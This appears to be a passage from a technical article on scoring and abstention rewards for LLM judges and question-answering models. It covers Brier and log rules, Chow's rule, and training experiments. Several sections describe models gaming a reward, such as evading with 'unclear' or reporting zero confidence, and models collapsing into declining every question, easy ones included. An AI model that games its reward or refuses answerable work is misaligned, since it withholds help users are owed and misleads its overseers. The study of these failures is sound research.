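| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0 |

With the log version, a judge expects a higher reward from evading whenever its belief in the answer it favors is below about 0.65. The developer has then unintentionally set an abstention threshold, and the judge will answer "unclear" even when it leans towards one answer, as long as its belief is below that threshold. With the single Brier version, evading never gives a higher expected reward, because even a judge with no idea which answer is better expects 0.25 for an honest guess.

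The doubled Brier penalty, which was harmful on open questions, is also just barely safe for a judge choosing between two options. The likelier option always has a probability of at least 0.5, and the doubled penalty stops favoring failure at exactly 0.5. With n possible verdicts, the likeliest has a probability of at least 1/n, so the highest safe weight on the Brier penalty is n/(n − 1). That is 2 for a pairwise judge and 4/3 for a fact-checker with four verdicts, and it approaches 1 as n grows. The log score is safe for a pairwise judge if its weight is below about 0.72.

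A pairwise judge also avoids the weak incentive that may have hurt accuracy on DeepMath. Under the single Brier version, expected reward rises with the chance of success, p, at a rate of 2p. This rate is at least 1 when p is at least 0.5, so the incentive to find the right verdict is never weaker than under the right-or-wrong reward.

All this assumes that "unclear" is never the right verdict. For a fact-checker, "not enough evidence" may be correct, and the grader should then score it like any other verdict.

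### Asking for one number

A simpler solution is to ask the judge only for the probability that B is better. A program can then pick B if the number is above 0.5 and A if it is below. The judge no longer chooses which event its probability is about. A report of 0 means that A is certainly better, and its penalty is 1 if that is wrong. The judge can lower its expected Brier penalty only by reporting its true belief or forming a better one.

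Li, Li and colleagues trained their judges with this format. It suits judges better than it suits most question-answering models, because a judge's possible verdicts are usually few and known in advance. A grader can report the probability that an answer is correct, and a fact-checker can report a probability for each possible verdict.

The developer can still add a bonus of 1 when the judge's number falls on the right side of 0.5, and half that when it is exactly 0.5. As with the earlier mix of the right-or-wrong reward and the Brier score, the judge does best only by reporting its true belief, and it has a stronger incentive to check its work.

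Some models assign a probability to each option directly instead of writing a number. *SanSi* and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describe a reward for such models. Training samples one option, and the reward is 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model choosing between A and B gives B a probability of 0.6, but B is right 70% of the time. The average reward is then 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 for samples of B and 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 for samples of A, so training makes B more likely. This continues until B's probability reaches 0.7, where both averages are zero. On average, each training step follows half the gradient of the Brier score, so it leads to the same probabilities as training on the Brier score.

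In three training runs of SanSi, a model that chooses among listed options, this reward gave an average ECE of 0.076, compared with 0.093 for ordinary training on the correct answers. Accuracy was about the same. *Narrow Decision Models* points out that sampling is needed only when the trainer learns whether the chosen option was right but not which other option would have been. A label on a pair of answers gives the correct verdict whichever answer the judge chose, so a developer can train a pairwise judge directly on the Brier score, without the noise from sampling.

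This reward would be a bad choice for a judge that writes its confidence as text. The judge would earn 1 − c if right and −c if wrong, or p − c on average, so it would do best by always writing 0. The version for direct probabilities avoids this because each training step treats the subtracted probability as a fixed number and changes only how often the model picks the option.

A judge asked for one number can still give an unreadable reply. To discourage this, Tan and colleagues treated unreadable answers in their training as wrong with a confidence of 100. The original conflict can also return if the judge chooses what it is scored on. For example, a fact-checker that picks which claims to assess could lower its Brier penalty by picking only claims that are obviously true or false.

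## How much should a judge be paid for abstaining?

The log version of the joint reward sets an abstention threshold by accident when a judge can answer "unclear". A developer can set one deliberately by giving "cannot tell" its own reward. The size of that reward should depend on how much worse a wrong verdict is than no verdict.

### Chow's rule

In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out the best policy for machines that recognise characters, and he returned to it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The machine should reject a case, leaving it for a person, when the probability of the most likely answer is below a threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates this threshold to the highest chance of error worth accepting, which is the penalty for rejecting a case divided by the penalty for getting it wrong, both measured relative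 to a correct answer.

Suppose sending a comparison to a person costs $2, an uncaught wrong verdict costs $20, and a correct verdict costs nothing. The ratio of the review cost to the error cost is 0.1, so the judge should abstain whenever it is less than 90% sure.

The same rule works with rewards. If a correct verdict earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs L, a verdict with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of

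p − (1 − p)L.

The expected score for answering is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so this is the abstention threshold. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9, as in the dollar example.

A developer can get the same threshold without penalties by rewarding abstention. Kalai and colleagues show that deducting L points for an error is equivalent to giving L/(1 + L) points for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for abstaining then equals the threshold, as in the earlier example of a tie that earned 0.75.

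Saying that abstaining is better than being wrong doesn't determine how much to reward it. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty above zero for a wrong answer fits that ranking, so the confidence threshold for answering could be 1% or 99%.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a classifier using Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8 only has to determine whether a probability is above or below 0.8, because 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A reward with a single threshold therefore can't teach a judge to tell 0.88 from 0.96.

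However, the rule works well only if the judge's confidence is accurate. If a judge assigns its verdicts a 90% chance of being correct when only 70% are, then with a penalty of 3 it should gain 0.6 per verdict by its own estimate, but it actually loses 0.2 on average and would have done better to abstain every time.

### Why a pairwise judge needs a penalty above 1

Scoring +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error is a common way to discourage guessing. It works on open questions, where a model's best answer may have only a 10% chance of being right. But when a judge chooses between A and B, the likelier option always has a probability of at least 0.5, which is exactly the threshold for a penalty of 1. Abstaining is then never strictly better than picking a letter, and it only equals it when the judge has no lean at all. To make abstention pay, the penalty must be above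 1. (This follows from Chow's formula and isn't an experimental finding.)

By the same reasoning, if a judge has n possible verdicts, the penalty must be above 1/(n − 1) for abstention ever to be the best reply. For a fact-checker with four verdicts, any penalty above 1/3 is enough.

The table shows what different penalties do to a pairwise judge whose beliefs are accurate and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.

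| Penalty for an error | Abstention threshold | Cases declined | Accuracy on the rest | Average reward | Average reward if it never abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 83.3% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 50% | 87.5% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 80% | 95% | 0.10 | −1.50 |

With a penalty of 3, the judge abstains on half the cases. It is right on 87.5% of the rest, which is above the 75% threshold because the threshold is the lowest confidence at which it gives a verdict. Out of 100 cases, errors fall from 25 to about 6, but the user also loses about 31 correct verdicts.

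Chow's 1970 paper shows that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds. Raising the threshold slightly declines only cases with confidence near that threshold, so their chance of being wrong is known. For example, if raising it from 0.75 to 0.77 declines four more cases in 100, about one of them would have been an error. Adding up the expected errors from successive increases gives the error rate without any labels, provided the judge's confidence levels are accurate. If a labelled sample contains more errors than calculated, the judge is overconfident.

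### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Test designers have usually applied error penalties without telling the model. A judge trained under one fixed penalty might learn it from experience, but a judge without that training can only guess how cautious to be. The right level of caution also varies with the harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of an elevator.

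One proposal is an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule next to the question. For a penalty of 1, the prompt could state that correct answers earn 1 and incorrect answers earn −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct. With no penalty, the prompt could instruct the model to make its best guess.

Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA in February 2026, with four models that were then at or near the frontier. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. In the table, scores with a penalty of 1 are the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones.

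| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Score with penalty 1, rule not stated | Score with penalty 1, rule stated | The same, with the consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four models scored higher when the prompt stated the penalty. The ranking changed too. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy, yet it beat GPT-5 and Grok 4 once errors cost 1 and the prompt didn't mention it, because it had left about a third of the questions unanswered. When the prompt stated the penalty, it fell back to last place. (Kalai and colleagues used default settings and warn that this isn't a controlled comparison of models.)

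A developer who looked only at accuracy would drop the consistency check, even though it improves the penalised score. When no rule was stated, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from about 28% of questions to 9%, but it also lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%. The other three models lost accuracy as well.

Kalai and colleagues also report that with open rubrics the check helps even when errors carry no penalty. But in that case, they replaced the check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. A developer could use that step without stating any rule, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

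At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative average scores without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them with a score of 0. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were correct at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. In all but one case in Kalai and colleagues' results, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough.

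These models were answering questions, not judging answers. A developer can easily put the same sentence in a judge's prompt, but should first check how many verdicts are possible. For a pairwise judge, a stated penalty of 1 amounts to an instruction never to abstain. Kalai and colleagues concede that open rubrics also make the test less like ordinary use, because people rarely tell a model what confidence they require. That matters less for judges, since a developer usually writes a judge's prompt once and knows what the verdicts are for.

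### From one threshold to all of them

A proper scoring rule combines offers to abstain at many thresholds. Schervish worked out the general theory for binary outcomes in 1989. Tan and colleagues apply this theory to joint rewards. They credit the idea of averaging Kalai's penalties across thresholds to two other 2026 papers, both by Wu and colleagues.

Suppose the judge gives a verdict with confidence c. A program then applies an abstention test at every threshold t between 0 and 1. If c is above t, the verdict counts, and it earns 1 if correct and loses t/(1 − t) if wrong. If c is below t, the program treats the reply as an abstention, which earns 0. The final reward is a weighted average over all the tests. With a weight of 2(1 − t), a correct verdict earns

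∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²,

and a wrong verdict earns

−∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) · t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c².

This is exactly the Brier-based joint reward of Damani and colleagues.

The identity also explains why a judge scores best on average by reporting its true belief. A judge with a belief of 0.7 does best if its verdict counts in every test with a threshold below 0.7 and in none above it. At a threshold of 0.6, its verdict has an expected reward of 0.25, and at 0.9 it has an expected loss of 2. If the judge reports 0.99, its verdict also counts in the tests between 0.7 and 0.99, where it loses on average, and the weighted losses add up to 0.29², or 0.084. If it reports 0.5, its verdict doesn't count in the tests between 0.5 and 0.7, where it would gain on average, and the weighted gains it misses add up to 0.2², or 0.04. Both totals equal the Brier losses given earlier.

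Averaging over thresholds gives a strictly proper rule as long as every threshold has some weight. If a range of thresholds has no weight, the judge loses nothing by misreporting within it. The right-or-wrong reward puts all its weight at a threshold of zero, and a single abstention option puts it all at the threshold the developer chooses.

For a pairwise judge, the tests with thresholds below 0.5 reward picking the right answer, and those above 0.5 reward honest confidence. An honest judge's confidence is never below 0.5, so its verdict counts in every test with a threshold below that. Together, those tests add 0.75 to the reward for a correct verdict and subtract 0.25 for a wrong one. The difference is 1, the same as under the right-or-wrong reward.

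The weights also show which mistakes a rule penalises most. The hybrid of the Brier and log scores, which leans towards underconfidence, gives every threshold a weight of 1, five times the Brier version's weight at a threshold of 0.9. If most users of a judge will act only on verdicts with confidence above 80% or 90%, a developer could reasonably move most of the weight to that range and leave a little everywhere else.

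A single reward for abstaining makes sense when all users have roughly the same losses from errors and abstentions. When those losses differ between users or may change, a reported probability lets each user apply Chow's rule to their own losses.

### Ties, conflicts and missing evidence

A judge may have no winner to report for quite different reasons, and each calls for a different response from the user.

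| Situation | Honest reply | How to check it | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are equally good | "Tie" | Raters also call them equal | Use either answer |
| The sources contradict each other | "Conflicting evidence" | Annotators find material support on both sides | Weigh the sources |
| The sources don't settle the claim | "Not enough evidence" | Annotators can't settle it from the same sources | Look for more evidence |
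| The evidence settles it, but the judge can't work it out | "Cannot tell" | A forced verdict is no better than chance | Ask a stronger judge or a person |

The replies in the top three rows are claims about the answers or the evidence, so the grader can check them against labels and score them like any other verdict. Only "cannot tell" needs a fixed reward, because it describes the judge's own state.

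If all four replies earn a fixed 0, the judge has no reason to choose the true one. Suppose a fact-checker thinks "conflicting evidence" is the right label with probability 0.6, and a correct verdict earns 1 while a wrong one loses 1. If "conflicting evidence" counts as a verdict, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is more than the 0 for abstaining. If it earns a fixed 0 instead, the judge would do equally well by answering "cannot tell" or "tie", so the user can't learn anything from which one it picks.

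Research on question answering has found even more reasons to withhold an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) groups unanswerable questions into six overlapping types. One type is questions that lack a needed detail, such as how much of a drug, dosed per kilogram, to give a dog of unstated weight. Another is questions to which nobody knows the answer. The other four cover false premises, answers that may be out of date, matters of opinion, and unclear intent.

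Voting among repeated verdicts can also produce a tie when no single verdict was a tie. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked judges for four verdicts on each pair, two in each order, and counted a 2–2 split as a tie (*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*). With the judge Qwen3.6-27B at its least random setting, 929 votes split this way. In 905 of them, all four verdicts favored whichever answer came first, so these ties came from a position bias rather than equally good answers.

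Unreadable replies can also be counted as abstentions. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, nearly 82% of Claude Haiku 4.5's outputs were invalid. Their voting rule abstains when invalid replies are the most common result, so a count of abstentions alone would make a formatting failure look like caution.

An explicit option also avoids arguments about what counts as abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues use a broad definition that includes answers with caveats, and they use a small language model to classify each reply. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. That may be good enough for a benchmark, but it would be a weak basis for a reward, because a judge could give a verdict with a caveat and sometimes earn the reward for abstaining as well. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition for AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools.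 An agent that takes the forbidden action fails the test even if it expresses doubts about it.

### Testing for evasion with paired cases

Any reward for abstaining could make judges abstain too often, and measuring abstention only where it is appropriate won't reveal this. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model that always abstains would score 100%. They also measured how often abstentions were justified and found that over-abstention was rare in the models they tested. A model trained with a large reward for abstaining might behave differently.

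A better test pairs each unanswerable case with an answerable one that is nearly identical. For some of their maths and science questions, Kirichenko and colleagues paired the original with a copy that left out the background information needed to answer it. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 263 such pairs for agents. The agent should act in one version and abstain in the other, and the two differ by a single change to the instructions, the tools or the environment. In one task, the agent has to confirm that a policy file is the approved 2024 draft. In the version where it should abstain, the file's metadata gives 2024 but an official registry gives 2025.

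An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. An agent that ignores the content and abstains at random with probability q passes with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 of the models passed fewer than half. Liu and colleagues found that this ability was largely independent of how well a model completed ordinary tasks, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will abstain at the right times.

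The same method would suit judges, although these results come from agents. For a fact-checking judge, a developer could take a claim that the evidence clearly supports and remove the decisive passage, which changes the right verdict to "not enough evidence". Adding a credible source that contradicts the claim would instead change it to "conflicting evidence". For a pairwise judge, the developer could take a pair in which one answer contains a known error and correct the error, so that the right verdict becomes "tie". A judge that responds "tie" or "cannot tell" instead of working out the answer would fail the original cases, which have clear answers.

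However, the answerable half needs to be clear enough that a judge should answer it. If the penalty for an error is 9, a judge that is 85% sure is right to abstain, and the test shouldn't count that as evasion. The pair score also treats a needless abstention and a missed one as equally bad, so it can show whether a judge distinguishes answerable cases from unanswerable ones, but a developer can't use it to decide how much to reward abstaining.

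### The best judge depends on the cost of abstaining

Changing the score for an abstention can reverse the ranking of two judges, even if neither changes its behaviour. Feng and colleagues measured this by running Qwen3.6-27B at two temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's replies are. Each decision combined four verdicts, and the system abstained unless one answer got more votes than any other result. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut wrong decisions by 12.8 percentage points and correct decisions by 1.9 points, while abstentions rose by 14.7 points.

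If an error counts as a loss of 1 and an abstention as a loss of c, switching to the low temperature changes the average loss by −0.128 + 0.147c, so the low temperature is better when c is below about 0.87. But the test used only 40 answer pairs, and allowing for chance, the data firmly support the low temperature only when c is below 0.165. In Chow's formula, this corresponds to a penalty of about 5 or more, or an abstention threshold of at least 0.835.

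Abstention penalties above 0.5 hardly matter for a pairwise judge. A coin toss between two answers is wrong half the time, so its average penalty is 0.5, and a user who would penalize abstentions more than that would do better to break ties with a coin. This coin rule also changes how the temperatures compare. Lowering the temperature to 0 raised the share of votes that split 2–2 from 19% to 39%. When a coin decided those ties, the lower temperature raised accuracy by 8.0 points instead of reducing it by 1.9. Either change could be due to chance on 40 pairs, but in a later analysis of 240 pooled pairs, the low temperature was still 2.9 points more accurate with the coin rule.

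Ties rose by 37 points on pairs where the judge had only a weak overall preference at temperature 1, but by less than 1 point where it had clearly favoured the correct answer. Although most of these ties came from a bias towards the first position, abstaining on them wasn't unreasonable, because the bias mainly decided cases where the judge had little other basis for choosing.

A developer who knows the penalty for abstaining can use it to choose how to run a judge. On 120 new pairs, Feng and colleagues used earlier measurements of the same judges to choose between a single verdict and a four-verdict vote for each abstention penalty from 0 to 1. This reduced the average penalty by 3.0 points compared with always using a single verdict, though they planned this comparison only after collecting the data.

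## What happens when models are trained with a reward for abstaining?

Models trained with a reward for abstaining usually make far fewer errors, but they also give fewer correct answers, and some stop answering altogether. The experiments below all trained models that answer questions, not judges.

Most such training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for an error. By Chow's rule, if the penalty is L, the model should abstain when its probability of being correct is below L/(1 + L).

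### Raising the penalty for errors

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) call this method Reinforced Hesitation in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They trained a separate copy of a small model for each penalty, using Qwen3.5-4B on 3,994 competition maths problems and Qwen3-1.7B on 25,600 medical multiple-choice questions.

| Penalty | Intended threshold | Maths: correct | Maths: wrong | Maths: declined | Medical: correct | Medical: wrong | Medical: declined |
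|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 31.9% | 21.9% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% | 78.9% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 6.3% | 0.9% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | under 0.4% | under 0.4% | 99.6% |

On maths, a penalty of 1 removed almost half the errors and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The model also chose fairly well which problems to decline. It usually declined 154 of them, and the copy trained without a penalty was right on those only 34% of the time, compared with 88.5% overall.

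The medical model abstained on almost every question at a penalty of 10, which may be the best policy available. The threshold was 0.91, and even the most selective of the other medical models was right on only 87% of the questions it answered, so that model's answers would have lost points on average under the same penalty.

Training failed more clearly on logic puzzles. With a penalty of 20, Qwen3-1.7B learned to decline every puzzle, which earns 0. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 per puzzle when scored with the penalty of 20, so training had missed a much better policy. That copy nearly failed the same way. It declined 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80, but only about 10% by step 300.

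A single model trained with varying penalties, each stated in the prompt, adapted only weakly to them. Its abstention rate on maths varied by 8 points across the penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained copies.

### Changing the reward for abstaining

A developer can also fix the penalty at 1 and vary the reward for abstaining, r. The threshold for answering is then (1 + r)/2. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved web pages. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used two smaller models and medical multiple-choice questions.

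| Model | Reward for abstaining | Intended threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B | −0.5 | 0.25 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | −0.25 | 0.38 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0 | 0.50 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
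| Qwen-3-4B | 0.3 | 0.65 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.25 | 0.38 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0 | 0.50 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Before training, Llama answered 48.8% of the CRAG questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly. Training with a reward of 0 for abstaining more than halved its errors and still raised its accuracy. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised accuracy further, to 60.3%, but the model still answered 39.5% incorrectly and almost never abstained.

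Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining. However, they measure performance as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so an abstention also counts as 0 in their measure. For a user who values an abstention at half a correct answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 51.6, compared with 49.2 for the model trained with 0.

Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so small differences in their results mean little, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% abstention is too large to be chance. When trained with an abstention reward of 0.3, Granite declined every question and scored 0.30 per question. The copy trained with a reward of 0 would have scored about 0.32 under the same rule, so a model that answered nothing did almost as well by the developer's own scoring.

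Training can also fail to produce any abstention. On maths problems, Granite said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training and never after training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining. Jha and colleagues then taught it by imitation to decline medical questions it had got wrong. After that, a reward of 0 led it to decline 96% of the maths problems.

### The abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the ordinary three-level reward, with a penalty of 1, could quickly teach a model to abstain on every question. This happened when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions people had typed into a search engine, with 64 questions per training batch. Once the model always abstained, every response earned the same reward, so it stopped learning.

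They traced this "abstention trap" to groups of samples that contain only errors and abstentions, which dominated the groups that affect abstention early in training. Suppose a model gives eight replies to a hard question, six wrong and two abstentions, and the penalty is L. The average reward is −0.75L and the standard deviation is 0.433L. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the signal for each reply is:

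- abstention: 0.75L / 0.433L = +1.73
- error: −0.25L / 0.433L = −0.58

The penalty L cancels out in this group, so a penalty of 0.01 pushes the model towards abstaining as hard as a penalty of 10. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a similar cancellation for an extra reward given to AI agents for predicting their next observation. Training collapsed at every weight tested for that reward, across a tenfold range.

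The relative sizes of the rewards are partly preserved if a group contains correct answers, errors and abstentions. With one correct answer, five errors and two abstentions, the signal for abstaining is +0.71 when the penalty for an error is 1 and +1.21 when it is 9. This is probably why Llama's abstention rate on CRAG still rose with the reward for abstaining, even though Wei and colleagues used GRPO. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version that subtracts the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, which fully preserves the relative sizes in every group.

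Dividing can also make a model answer too readily. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a model that answers so rarely that a group contains at most one answer. In a group of eight, that answer gets +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the penalty, so the effective threshold is 0.5. With a penalty of 9, a model with a 60% chance of being right would learn to answer, even though such answers lose 3 points on average.

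### Why a silent model can stay silent

Che and colleagues also produced collapse with a training method that doesn't divide, so the division isn't the only cause. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, called the KL penalty, which should pull a model back if it starts refusing everything. Che and colleagues prove that this pull can vanish along with the reward signal.

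Let a be the probability that the model answers a question. Training adjusts the log-odds of answering, v, which start at v₀. The two forces on v are

reward: a(1 − a) × (expected reward for answering)

KL penalty: −a(1 − a) × β(v − v₀),

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Both contain the factor a(1 − a), which is 0.106 when the model answers 88% of the time and about 0.001 when it answers 0.1% of the time. If the model almost never answers, it almost never finds out that an answer would have earned a reward. The KL penalty also averages over the replies the model now gives, nearly all of them abstentions that the original model might have given too.

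The total KL penalty for always abstaining is also small. For a model that originally abstained 12% of the time, the penalty is ln(1/0.12) ≈ 2.1 multiplied by a weight that is typically between 0.001 and 0.05.

According to Che and colleagues, the model stops answering easy questions because easy and hard questions share the internal signal that controls whether it answers, so errors on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones. The collapse requires this sharing, a separate abstention action, and a mix of questions on which answering everything loses points. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

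Researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions with a reward for abstaining. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, which is good evidence that this signal had caused the model to abstain on the easy ones.

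A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly in a single run, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

Che and colleagues suggest that Wei and colleagues avoided the collapse because answering everything didn't lose points on their data. This is consistent with Llama's results before training. It gave more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG, but on the questions Gao and colleagues used, it was right 38.7% of the time and wrong 55.3%. However, models don't always collapse when answering everything would lose points. The maths model trained with a penalty of 10 was in that position and kept answering most problems.

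### Moving abstention out of training

To fix this, Che and colleagues propose having the model answer every question and report its confidence, then abstain only if that confidence is below the user's threshold. They use the joint reward of Damani and colleagues but raise the weight on correctness from 1 to 2, which strengthens the incentive to improve accuracy when confidence is low.

With this reward, the small model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69% and its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. These results show that the models kept answering questions, but they are weaker evidence about the quality of the models' confidence estimates. If the small model's two figures cover the same questions, reporting 69% confidence every time would have scored 0.21, slightly better than its actual estimates. The researchers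 also read confidence from the model's internal state and didn't test confidence written as text.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared written confidence with direct training on abstention, which scored higher. For the written-confidence method, they trained their maths model with a joint reward like that of Damani and colleagues, then discarded answers whose stated confidence was below the threshold for each penalty. At a penalty of 1, this model scored only 1.5 points per 100 problems less than the copy trained to abstain. At a penalty of 10, it answered 42.7% of problems correctly and 2.6% wrongly, compared with 62.9% and 2.8% for the copy trained to abstain. It lost many correct answers because their stated confidence was below the 0.91 threshold. However, the same confidence model worked for every penalty, while direct training needed a new copy for each.

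### Rewards that follow the model's success rate

Gao and colleagues instead reward abstention only when the model seems unable to answer. If any reply in the group is correct, correct answers earn 1, and errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use the right-or-wrong reward. Under that reward, errors and abstentions earn the same, so a group without a correct answer has no effect on training.

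The results below are for the search-engine questions used in training.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Three-level reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
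| Three-level reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

KARL recovers many correct answers but also brings back errors, so whether it improves on the three-level reward depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Across eight comparisons (two models on four datasets), KARL wins seven when the penalty for an error is 1, but loses six when the penalty is 3.

This pattern makes sense because KARL changes the abstention threshold. Suppose seven of the eight replies are answers, each with a probability p of being right. If at least one of them is right, the eighth reply gains 2p on average by answering instead of abstaining. If all seven are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − p)⁷, answering gains 2p − 2, a loss. Overall, answering pays when p is greater than (1 − p)⁷, so the threshold is about 0.20. (Dividing by the standard deviation raises it only to 0.22.)

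With 16 replies per group, the threshold is below 0.15, and it rises towards 0.5 as the model abstains more. The threshold therefore depends on the group size and how often the model currently abstains, and no part of the reward represents how harmful an error would be.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjust the signal for abstaining by 1 − 2p, where p is the share of correct answers among the group's attempts. Putting this adjustment directly into the reward increases the reward for abstaining in the group with one correct answer, five errors and two abstentions. That raises the group's average and spread, so the signal for the correct answer falls from 2.12 to 1.54. When they trained a model this way, its average accuracy fell by 0.76 points. TIAR therefore makes the adjustment after the division, which leaves the signal for correct answers at 2.12.

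With a penalty of 1, TIAR keeps the intended threshold of p = 0.5 because its adjustment is zero there. With a penalty of 3, the same formula would move the threshold below the intended 0.75. An adjustment of L − (1 + L)p would be zero at the intended threshold for any penalty L, but nobody seems to have tested it.

The adjustment also doesn't remove the pressure behind the abstention trap. With six errors and two abstentions, it raises the signal for abstaining from 1.73 to 2.73. The gains over the three-level reward were small. In one training run, Llama made better abstention decisions on 17 of 31 datasets. If each dataset were a coin flip, a result at least that good would occur more than a third of the time.

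### Abstaining partway through reasoning

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) leave the answering model unchanged and train a small network to estimate, from the model's internal state as it reasons, the probability that the final answer will be right. A correct answer earns 1 and an error earns 0, and the model stops and abstains if the estimate falls below the reward for abstaining. A user can change this threshold without retraining.

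Phi-3 got 16% of difficult olympiad problems right when it answered all of them. When it abstained on 90% of them, 64% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the baseline methods. At the same abstention rate, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the baselines. Stopping early also saves computation, because wrong attempts tend to be longer. The method requires access to the model's internal state, and it is less useful for a judge that gives its verdict after a sentence or two.

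### What to test on judges

CRAG contains some questions close to a pairwise judge's task, such as "Which is larger, A or B?" On these, the training of Wei and colleagues raised correct answers from 49.5% to 68.9% and cut errors from 39.8% to 16.5%. This is encouraging, but judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 100 such questions. The trained model also declined to answer 14.6% of them, although with two options and a penalty of 1 for errors, abstaining never has a higher expected reward than choosing the likelier option. It may have learned to abstain on open questions and done the same here.

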